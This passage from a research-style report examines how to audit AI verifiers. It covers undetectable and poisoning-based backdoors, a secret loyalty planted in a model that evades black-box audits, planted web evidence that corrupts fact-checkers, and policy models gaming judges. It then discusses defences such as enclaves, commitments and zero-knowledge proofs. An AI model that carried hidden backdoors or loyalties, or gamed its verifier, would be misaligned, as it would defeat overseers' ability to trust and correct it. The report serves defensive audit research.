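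The white-box theorem is more troubling for supporters of inspection, because it shows that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. The builder follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for specific networks with one hidden layer, under stronger assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, but not for large language models. It remains open whether someone could hide a backdoor this well in a language-model judge.

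The theorem means that an auditor with full access to a finished verifier cannot, in general, certify that it has no backdoor. Nor can the auditor generally certify that small changes to an input won't flip the verdict, because a backdoored model can be indistinguishable from one that really has this property. White-box audits are still useful because they can find accidental faults and badly hidden backdoors.

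An attacker who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data has less power than the builder. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with white-box access can reconstruct the hidden rule behind such a backdoor from no more labelled examples than the attacker used. This works because the defender can run the same training that taught the model the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender must already have examples that trigger the backdoor, so the result doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know one exists. It also doesn't apply to a builder who tampers with the random numbers or the weights.

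Access to the training data can be more useful than further questioning of the model. Lamerton and Roger found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that black-box audits mostly missed a loyalty planted in a model, even when the auditors knew whom it favoured, while a check of the training data found poisoned examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. They showed that some backdoors survive a little further training. The client can instead average the model's verdicts over several slightly altered copies of each input. This works if the alterations are larger than the secret change that triggers the backdoor. However, larger alterations make the verdicts less accurate, and a builder who knows about the defence can prepare for it.

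The other option is to check the training itself by having the builder prove that it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers from a source the client trusts. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. This check works only if the client can specify the procedure, so it offers much less protection to a client who hires the builder for its expertise and lets the builder choose the procedure.

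## Should a fact-checking verifier rely on public sources?

A fact-checking model's verdicts depend on both its weights and its sources, which other people wrote, so an auditor can't predict the verdicts from the weights alone. If the sources are public, outsiders can reproduce a verdict and contest it. They may also be able to change it by publishing false pages for the model to retrieve.

### From a text to a verdict

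Suppose an AI model writes that the Kestrel, an imaginary electric heater, went on sale in 2023 and that its maker recalled it in May 2026 because of a fire risk. The checker first splits the sentence into separate claims, since the sale date could be right and the recall wrong. For each claim, it searches its sources for passages with similar wording or meaning. The search may return dozens, so the checker selects the few that seem most relevant. A language model, the judge, then reads the claim and these passages and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or do neither. In some checkers, fixed rules can then override the judge's verdict, for instance if it returns "supported" without marking any passage as support.

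Each step can go wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) traces the evidence for 293 ready-made claims from the search to the verdict. Some concerned facts in Wikipedia, and the others came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking websites had investigated. The judge, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, read at most eight passages per claim.

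The researchers ran the checker with two sets of sources. The small stores held only evidence that human annotators had selected. The full collections held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, an archive of web pages. For 228 claims, the annotators had recorded which evidence settles the matter, so the researchers could see where the checker lost it:

| What happened when the verdict was wrong | Small stores | Full collections |
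|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the selection dropped it | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The judge received all the evidence | 56 | 20 |
| **Total errors** | **62** | **90** |

A better search could have prevented hardly any of the errors with the small stores, but most errors with the full collections occurred when the evidence was incomplete. The last row is less certain for the full collections because, for AVeriTeC, the researchers could confirm only that the judge had received something from each page the annotators cited, not that it had received the right passage.

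One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country. The search found a sentence that contradicts this, and the judge's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but the judge then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". An auditor who saw only the final answer would probably suspect a gap in the sources, although the sources contained the needed evidence and the judge's reasoning was correct.

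With the small stores, the checker answered "not enough information" on 33 claims even though the judge had all the evidence needed for a definite verdict. The judge abstained on 15 of these, and a rule overturned its verdict on the other 18. One rule, meant for claims about who said what, blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared". The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65.

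An auditor can't tell from verdicts alone which of these things happened. Pavlíček and colleagues could tell because they had saved the passages the judge read and the verdict it gave before the rules were applied. An owner could give an auditor the same records without revealing the judge's weights.

A larger collection also made the checker abstain less often. On 65 Wikipedia claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", it abstained 49 times with the small stores and only 14 times with all of Wikipedia. For 39 of these claims, the small stores contained nothing about the subject, which made abstaining easy. With all of Wikipedia, the checker usually found something related and gave a definite verdict. The researchers did not examine whether some of those verdicts were justified.

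They had also used the 293 claims while developing the system. A stronger judge might make fewer mistakes, but when they gave ten judges identical passages, all ten, including a model with 122 billion parameters, abstained on some claims that had a definite answer.

### One model, three kinds of evidence

An experiment from August 2026 changed the evidence and kept the judge the same. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 AVeriTeC claims with the same prompt under three conditions:

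| Evidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 51 | 81.0% | 70–89% |
| Passages from a simple word-matching search | 24 | 38.1% | 27–50% |
| The annotators' reference evidence | 55 | 87.3% | 77–93% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the simple formula for error rates.

Even 63 claims are enough to show that the retrieved passages made the model's verdicts less accurate. Without evidence, the model got 51 right and 12 wrong. With the passages, it got only 24 right. If the passages corrected all 12 errors, they must also have turned 39 right verdicts wrong. If the passages made no real difference, and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 12 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

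The sample is too small to show that the reference evidence was better than none, because the difference is only four claims. Even if the evidence corrected four verdicts and spoiled none, four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. On a second sample of 55 climate claims from social media, the model gave 38 correct verdicts without evidence, 33 with retrieved passages and 39 with reference evidence. These differences could easily be due to chance.

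The retrieved passages probably contained little of use. In a wider test, the same kind of search recovered only about 13% of the relevant evidence for AVeriTeC claims. A model that has to judge by the evidence may answer "not enough evidence" even if it could have settled the claim from memory. The researchers scored that answer as wrong, and their figures don't separate it from approving a false claim, which does more harm. Letting the model ask for a second search raised its accuracy to only 47.6%.

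The other two scores may overstate the model's ability. The model could have seen the published fact-checks in its training data. Most AVeriTeC claims are also false, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would do fairly well. The reference evidence is annotators' answers to questions about the claim, which Pavlíček and colleagues describe as written with the verdict in view.

Poor evidence doesn't always lower a judge's accuracy. On AVeriTeC, two older and weaker Llama models did better with retrieved passages than without, by 6.8 and 21.6 percentage points. A weaker model gets fewer answers right on its own, so poor evidence has fewer correct answers to overturn. An owner who reports a judge's accuracy should also report what evidence the judge had, since a judge that scores 87% on hand-picked evidence may do far worse with evidence it retrieves itself.

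### What outsiders gain from public sources

If a checker uses public sources, anyone can look up the claim and compare the result with the verdict. The maker of the Kestrel could point out that the cited page concerns a different heater. Researchers can also count how many sources are missing from the checker's archive. Pavlíček and colleagues found that annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the AVeriTeC claims, but the public archive contained every cited page for only 39 of them. If the archive had been private, outsiders would have seen the poor verdicts but not the missing pages.

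Public collections also let researchers compare parts of a checker fairly. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for the 830 difficult research questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*, because commercial web search changes constantly and its workings aren't public. When they gave GPT-5 a better search method and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. On the live web, changes to the pages or the search engine between the two tests might have explained the difference.

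The live web has the advantage of being current, which is why *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for datasets, used live search instead of a fixed collection. A checker whose sources end in April 2026 can't confirm a recall in May, however good its judge is.

### Planted evidence

Anyone who wants a verifier to approve a false claim can publish pages that support it. For example, the maker of a dangerous heater may want to deny that it was recalled, or a competitor may want to invent a recall. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that defences that look for hidden commands to the AI system don't help against pages that contain false statements but no commands.

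A single false page can sharply reduce a model's accuracy if it ranks first in the search results. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. When they placed one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still available, with no limit on searches, but the model rarely looked further when sources disagreed. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and they were answering questions rather than checking claims. The researchers also guaranteed the false article the top position, whereas someone planting a false page on the real web would have to get it ranked there.

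In July 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured the effect on fact-checking itself. They gave checkers three documents for each of 638 claims and replaced none, one, two or all three with planted ones. They tested two models, four methods of checking and four kinds of planted material. Averaged over all the combinations, accuracy fell with each replacement:

| Planted documents, out of three | Average accuracy |
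|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8% |
| 1 | 35.0% |
| 2 | 27.4% |
| 3 | 11.9% |

The six possible labels ranged from "true" to "false" and included "uncertain", so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Each planted document replaced a genuine one, and losing those genuine documents may explain some of the decline. The experiment measures only the harm done once the checker reads a planted document, not how often one gets into the search results.

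None of the four methods withstood every kind of planting. The best result came from a method that assesses the evidence in several stages. Using GPT-5.4, its accuracy fell from 53.9% on clean evidence to 42.8% against one kind when all three documents were planted. Against the other three kinds, its accuracy fell to between 6.3% and 13.8%.

False material can also damage a checker during training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) planted sentences in a checker's training evidence and left the evidence for the test claims clean. The planted sentences made up 3.1% and 7.4% of the two evidence collections, but as much as 35.2% of what the search retrieved. In the worst case, the checker's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, fell from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9%. They trained each configuration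 only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Qazi and colleagues also developed a filter that receives 20 retrieved sentences and keeps the 10 that look least suspicious. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, whereas discarding 10 sentences at random would remove half. The filter restored most of the lost performance, including 73% to 80% on the collection where performance had fallen most, and did almost no harm when no sentences had been planted. An older defence, whose developers had reported 94% detection on a different kind of planted text, found only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences.

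Nobody has tested the new filter against someone who plants false information and knows how the filter works. This is a reason to keep a filter's details private for now, even if the sources it protects are public.

Models can also resist false content better if they know something about its source. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models misleading documents in 60 invented scenarios and asked whether to include each document in a summary for the user. With no help, the models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of them. With a warning about the source, the rates ranged from zero to 50%, and with both a warning and a fact-check of the content, from zero to 31.7%. The models date from 2025, and the scenarios supplied accurate warnings and fact-checks, which a real checker would have to obtain. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) similarly notes that systems that critique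 their own evidence still depend on the quality of their search and the reliability of their sources.

### Four ways to hold the sources

The danger of planting depends on who can write to the sources, and the benefits of openness depend on who can read them, so an owner can control the two kinds of access separately. Four arrangements do this to different degrees, as illustrated by the claim that its maker recalled the Kestrel in May 2026.

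Suppose the checker searches the live web on 1 June, finds the safety regulator's recall notice and returns "supported". A journalist repeats the check in August and gets "refuted". The notice may have moved, or a planted denial may now rank first. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark of web search by AI models, warns that pages may change, redirect, disappear or become blocked before someone rechecks them. The facts can change too, a problem that *TimeWarp* (2026) raises about tests on the live web. If the regulator cancelled the recall in July because the fault had been misdiagnosed, even the June verdict would need rechecking. The journalist can't tell what changed unless the checker saved the pages it read.

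A verifier could rely on a dated public snapshot. Suppose its owner saves a collection of pages on 1 June and publishes it. Anyone can search the same pages in August, and nobody can add a false one. If someone planted a false denial in May, it stays in the snapshot, where any reader could spot it. Planting content before the snapshot date can be cheap. Qazi and colleagues cite research showing that someone could get malicious content into widely used datasets, including Wikipedia snapshots, for under $60.

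With a snapshot from April, the verdict would be "not enough information", because the recall hadn't happened yet. The owner can reduce this problem by publishing new snapshots regularly. If the verdict changes between June and July, an outsider can compare the two collections and look for the page that caused the change. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) suggests testing the same system on the live web, on one snapshot and on several with different dates, since a result on one fixed collection doesn't show how well the system copes with change. But good snapshots take work. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the one that Chen and colleagues built.

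With a **private licensed collection**, the owner pays for access to a news archive and a database of product recalls. A stranger can't add a page, so a false denial would have to get past the editors of one of these sources. This is harder but possible, for example if a newspaper reprints the maker's press release. The checker returns "supported", and the public has to take this on trust. If the database omits the Kestrel, the verdict is "not enough information", and outsiders can't tell whether the notice was missing or the judge misread it. If a developer trains a policy model on these verdicts, the model may also learn to repeat the collection's mistakes.

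**A checker can keep its collection of sources private but show the passages it cites.** It returns "supported" with the source's name and date and the passage it relied on. Suppose it gives this verdict to the claim that all the heaters were recalled, and the cited passage reads, "The recall covers heaters made before March 2025." A reader can see that the claim is broader than the passage and that the checker missed the restriction. But the reader can't see the rest of the collection. If a later notice in it extended the recall to all heaters, the reader would wrongly conclude that the checker had made a mistake.

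| Arrangement | Who can repeat the check | Exposure to planting |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Nobody exactly, unless the checker saved what it read | High, at any time |
| Dated public snapshot | Anyone | Only before the snapshot date |
| Private licensed collection | The owner and any auditor it admits, if the owner keeps dated copies | Lower, because false material must get through a licensed source |
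| Private collection with cited passages | The same people, though any reader can check the cited passages | The same as for other private collections |

The last column is a judgement, because none of the contamination studies compared these arrangements. Fixed sources don't guarantee a fixed verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run on the full collections with the same settings, the judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims, yet 32 of its verdicts changed. Anyone repeating a check therefore needs the same model as well as the same sources, and should run it more than once before concluding that the original verdict was wrong.

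### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor may be unable to inspect what a checker used even if the sources are public. If the checker read live web pages in June and nobody saved them, an auditor in August can't examine what it read. Conversely, an owner can keep a licensed collection closed to the public but let an auditor search it, under a confidentiality agreement or by technical means.

Such an auditor could check whether the recall notice is in the collection, whether the search found it, whether it reached the judge, and whether a rule changed the verdict afterwards. None of these checks requires public access. The auditor could also add false documents to a copy of the collection and measure how much the checker's accuracy falls, as Wang and colleagues did, without putting anything false on the web. After each update, the auditor could rerun the same set of claims, as Pavlíček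 and colleagues suggest for collections that change continuously. These test claims can stay secret even if the sources are public, because access to the sources doesn't reveal which claims will be tested.

Public access still helps because the people a verdict concerns know their own case, and an auditor examines only a sample of verdicts. The Kestrel's maker would spot a wrong recall notice at once, just as an uninvited reader spotted the faults in SWE-Bench Pro months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Showing the cited passages preserves much of this benefit, but people can't point out evidence the checker overlooked unless they can search the collection.

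Publishing the list of sources also lets planters see which sites to target before the next snapshot. This risk is probably small for long-settled facts, such as the year a bridge opened, because the owner can use old snapshots and a false page is easier to recognise when many independent sources contradict it. For a recall announced last week, there may be only one genuine page to compare with a planted one. A private collection of vetted sources is easier to defend in such cases, provided that the checker shows the passages it cites and an independent auditor can search the rest.

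## Ways to show a verifier to auditors but not to those it checks

An owner who fears gaming can still show a verifier to some people, an approach Cofone and Strandburg call differentiated disclosure. They regard public disclosure as the gold standard, but would show details that invite gaming or copying only to auditors, expert agencies or courts.

### Who should see what

Cofone and Strandburg would begin with the error profile and the distribution of outcomes across groups, which they think anyone can see without risk. For a language-model judge, the distribution could be the share of replies it approves in each language. In socially important settings, they would require owners to publish both, along with how the error rates were calculated.

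An owner may object that it doesn't know its verifier's error rates, perhaps because nobody has established the right answers. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a missing error profile is itself a warning, and that policymakers could ban a system until its designer supplies one. The owner can still report the distribution of outcomes without knowing the right answers, and it would have to explain any marked difference between groups.

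Their claim that error rates are safe to publish needs qualifying when the system checks AI outputs, because a breakdown by kind of wrong answer, like the one Lyu and colleagues measured, would show developers where a judge is weak. A breakdown by language would reveal much less.

An owner can go a step further with partial disclosure, publishing a general description of the system, its intended uses, the sources of its training data, or its code with the sensitive lines removed. This information is useful but limited. If a company says that its hiring program considers fairness, for example, outsiders still can't tell whether the training data favour one group. Auditors need the data and the code to check that.

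With staged disclosure, the owner first releases facts that nobody can exploit, and has to release more if those facts look bad. If a verifier's published error rates were twice as high for Spanish as for English, a regulator could demand the rubric and the prompt next. The owner can also disclose documents to an intermediary, such as an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement or a judge who reads them in private. In what Cofone and Strandburg call a walled garden, only qualified researchers get access, and they may run only certain kinds of tests.

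Intermediaries can have conflicts of interest too. An auditor whose income depends on the owner may be lenient, so Cofone and Strandburg call for attention to who funds the work. Auditors also need two kinds of expertise. Auditing an automated judge of medical replies, for example, would require knowledge of both medicine and machine learning.

Suppose a non-profit organisation runs such a judge to grade medical chatbots. It has a general standard for good replies and a rubric for each question, and it checks doses against a drug database. The evidence on gaming suggests an arrangement like this:

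| Part | Who may see it | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by language | Everyone | Before use and after every change | They show how good the judge is without revealing which wrong answers pass |
| General standard | Everyone | Before use | Honest developers need to know what the judge should reward |
| Questions and their rubrics | Auditor, later everyone | Before use; after retirement | Together they work like an exam paper with its answer key |
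| Prompt and code | Auditor | Before use and after every change | A stray sentence in the prompt can shift verdicts |
| Weights | Auditor, under the owner's control | When other tests suggest a hidden fault | A developer with a copy could make unlimited private attempts |
| Drug database | Everyone, or the auditor if the licence forbids publication | Before use and after every update | Doctors and drug makers can spot wrong entries |
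| Past verdicts | Auditor | After each round of grading | They reveal systematic errors, but policy models could copy the gamed answers |

The general standard is the most debatable entry, because a model that learns it may also follow its faults. The row on weights may be impossible to carry out, because the non-profit has no weights to show if the judge is another company's closed model.

This arrangement leaves a practical problem. An auditor may approve one version of the judge, and the owner may then use another.

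### Retired tests and commitments

The simplest remedy is to publish test items once the owner has stopped using them. Outsiders can then look for faults, as the LessWrong user did with SWE-Bench Pro. But their findings come too late for anyone who has already relied on the scores, and the owner needs a steady supply of new items. If the new items closely resemble the old ones, developers can gain an advantage by training on the old ones.

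Publishing part of a set while keeping the rest in use gives an earlier warning of faults. MLCommons does this with 1,200 of AILuminate's practice prompts. If outsiders found faults in 60 of them, the estimated fault rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. That estimate applies to the hidden items only if the owner chose the public ones at random.

Neither kind of publication shows that the judge stayed the same. For that, an owner can use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code. Before the test begins, the owner publishes

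commitment = hash(verifier's files + a long random number)

Later, the owner gives the files and the random number to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If it matches, the files haven't changed since the owner published the commitment. The random number stops developers from computing the hashes of likely rubrics until one matches.

A commitment doesn't show that the owner used those files to produce the verdicts. The owner could also commit to several versions and later reveal the most flattering one, unless a public register allows only one commitment per test. And an owner with something to hide may refuse to reveal the files.

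An auditor with access to the committed verifier can rerun a random sample of verdicts. If the owner falsified 1% of them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a falsified one, by the rule of three. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls this approach commit-and-sample and describes it as a long-established way to audit outsourced computing. It works less well for language-model judges. Pavlíček and colleagues found that a judge's verdicts can change between identical runs, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the owner cheated.

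Commitments can also cover the calculations inside a model without adding much time. The method in *TensorCommitments* (2026) added 0.97% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model took to answer, and checking added another 0.12%.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave can show which program produced a result while keeping the program's inputs secret. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

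1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs a report of these hashes. The report includes a random number from the party that requested it, which proves that the report is new. This process is called remote attestation.
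4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
5. Each party sends its secret files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs only the code that both parties have approved, and sends the result only to the recipients they have chosen. It then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

The fourth step works only if the parties know which software a hash stands for. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Even one honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

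Either party may also want to keep some of its code secret, but secret code could send the other party's files out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party hide lines of code only if those lines use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google announced the first use of this method on a leading company's secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the method was meant to solve a dilemma in which either the evaluator had to trust the company with its prompts, or the company had to trust the evaluator with its model.

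The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed, and covered hazards such as cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, which its staff then assessed. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, using an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU). Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

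The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated both evaluations. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and the evaluators never saw the model's weights. In a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AISI, the model and the questions were both public, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

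The pilot was not fully blind, despite its name. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with public functions would have taken too much work. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, since each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

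These weaknesses matter more because an enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against the user. Here the cloud provider was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google, although stealing the prompts would have been much harder than reading them from an ordinary request to the model.

Trask and colleagues report that the extra computing was less than 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than the hardware does.

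### When the secret is a verifier

The pilot hid the test prompts from the model's owner and hid the model from the evaluators. AVERI's staff assessed the replies, so there was no automated verifier to hide. But the owner of the medical judge could use the same method by sending the judge's prompt, rubrics and weights into an enclave. The developer would send in its chatbot's replies, and the enclave would return a score.

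The main difference is what comes out. Google didn't need any result from the pilot, but a developer who submits replies to a judge usually wants to know how they did. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. Lyu and colleagues' training runs supplied up to 76,800 verdicts each, so the policy model could receive up to 76,800 bits about the judge. A single final score, given as a whole number from 0 to 100, carries at most

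log₂(101) ≈ 6.7 bits

An enclave therefore suits a final exam much better than it suits training.

AVERI could use Gemini without knowing how it worked, but here the auditor has to find out whether the judge works well. The auditor could read the judge's files under a confidentiality agreement and record their hash. The enclave can then show that each later verdict came from the version the auditor approved.

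The auditor could also send labelled outputs into the enclave and receive only the error rates. This is still a black-box test, but unlike in an ordinary one, the owner can't submit a special version of the judge for the audit without changing the hash, and can't misreport the verdicts. Goyal and colleagues' detectors could not spot such misreporting from yes-or-no answers. The owner and the auditor could also approve a program that examines the judge's activations and releases only a summary. But to follow up unexpected findings, the auditor would need the owner's approval for each new program.

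*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using enclaves with a secret verifier. A public agency would use a language model to score grant applications for a human panel. Applicants would not see the model or the rubric, since they could otherwise tailor their applications to the model instead of proposing good research.

Before evaluations begin, the agency publishes the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt and software in a public log. For each application, the enclave then produces a signed record that an appeal board can use to check that the agency used the approved rubric, that the model evaluated the application as submitted, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved hashes, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

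Bicakci argues that applicants who can't observe the model can't systematically exploit it, although they may learn something by seeing which projects receive funding. That is plausible for a researcher who applies once a year, but it doesn't hold for a policy model that receives thousands of verdicts.

### Linking an audit to the model in use

Google's pilot did not give the public a way to check that the Gemini model they use is the one in the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that includes such a check. The auditor and a regulator first agree on a test program and its data. An enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, with signed hashes of the model, the program and the data.

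When a member of the public later sends the model a prompt, the model runs in an enclave that compares the model's hash with the one in the log. The reply comes with a signed statement linking the reply to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A company therefore can't pass the audit with one model and give the public another. If the model were a verifier, the same step would let a developer confirm that a verdict came from the version whose error rates the auditor had published.

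Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Their type of enclave couldn't use a GPU, which made it slow and expensive:

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, without a GPU | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

Based on Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

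Enclaves with GPUs have since removed most of this penalty. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. *Trusting What You Cannot See* still calls enclaves impractical for running large models because of limited memory and slower performance. That remains a fair concern for the largest models, which need many GPUs at once. The double-blind pilot used only one GPU, and Trask and colleagues leave larger clusters to future work.

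Few customers can check an attestation today. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that companies renting AI models through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock cannot confirm that a model's answer came from an enclave.

### What attestation proves

Attestation can prove that a particular program ran on particular data and that nobody altered the result, but not that the program is a good check. Bicakci points out that if a rubric favours a certain style of proposal, the signed records will show only that the agency applied the flawed rubric consistently. A backdoor like those of Goldwasser and colleagues would also survive attestation, because the enclave would run the backdoored model unaltered.

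In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to prove that an AI agent's replies had gone through an open-source safety check, while keeping the agent itself secret. They tampered with the check, the signed report or the reply in 210 trials, and verification detected the tampering every time. But Llama Guard 3, one of the checks they used, missed 46% of the unsafe examples, so a user could have had valid proof that the check ran on a reply that was still unsafe.

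This design requires the check to be public, so a dishonest developer can look for harmful replies that the check approves. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. The enclave made the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one.

Their enclave also sent requests to models run by outside companies, including Llama Guard 3. It could prove which request the program sent, but not which model answered. Any judge that relies on another company's closed model has this weakness, unless that company uses an enclave too.

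Users still have to trust the chip maker, whose keys authenticate every attestation. If those keys leak, someone could forge one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that they must trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware from physical attacks. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves, so the parties also need to reject chips with known flaws.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets more likely to leak. Suppose each of three enclaves independently has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that all three are flawed, leaving no reliable result, is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is flawed and could leak the verifier is about 14%. An auditor might therefore welcome the extra enclaves, while an owner worried about gaming would prefer one.

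### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The owner commits to a model and then produces a proof that this model gave a certain output. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the model. For a verifier, the most useful thing to prove would be its error rate, for example that the committed model approved 49 of 191 bad outputs. The auditor would still have to check that the outputs were labeled correctly and that the owner hadn't seen them in advance.

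Checking such a proof is fast, taking about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer model in *NanoZK* (2026). Producing one takes much longer. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for 16 tokens took 104 seconds on ordinary processors with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 526 seconds with a larger version. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per proof on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but these proofs concern how a model was trained, not how it judged an output.

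*Sable* (2026), published in November, reports the newest figures, with a proof taking 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. With an input of about 4,000 tokens, the model took 1.86 seconds and the proof about 93. If a judge took as long on each of 12,000 replies, the size of AILuminate's official test, it would finish in about six hours on one GPU, and proving all its verdicts would take almost 13 days. That would be practical for an occasional audit, especially with several GPUs, but proving the 76,800 verdicts of a single training run would take one GPU 82 days.
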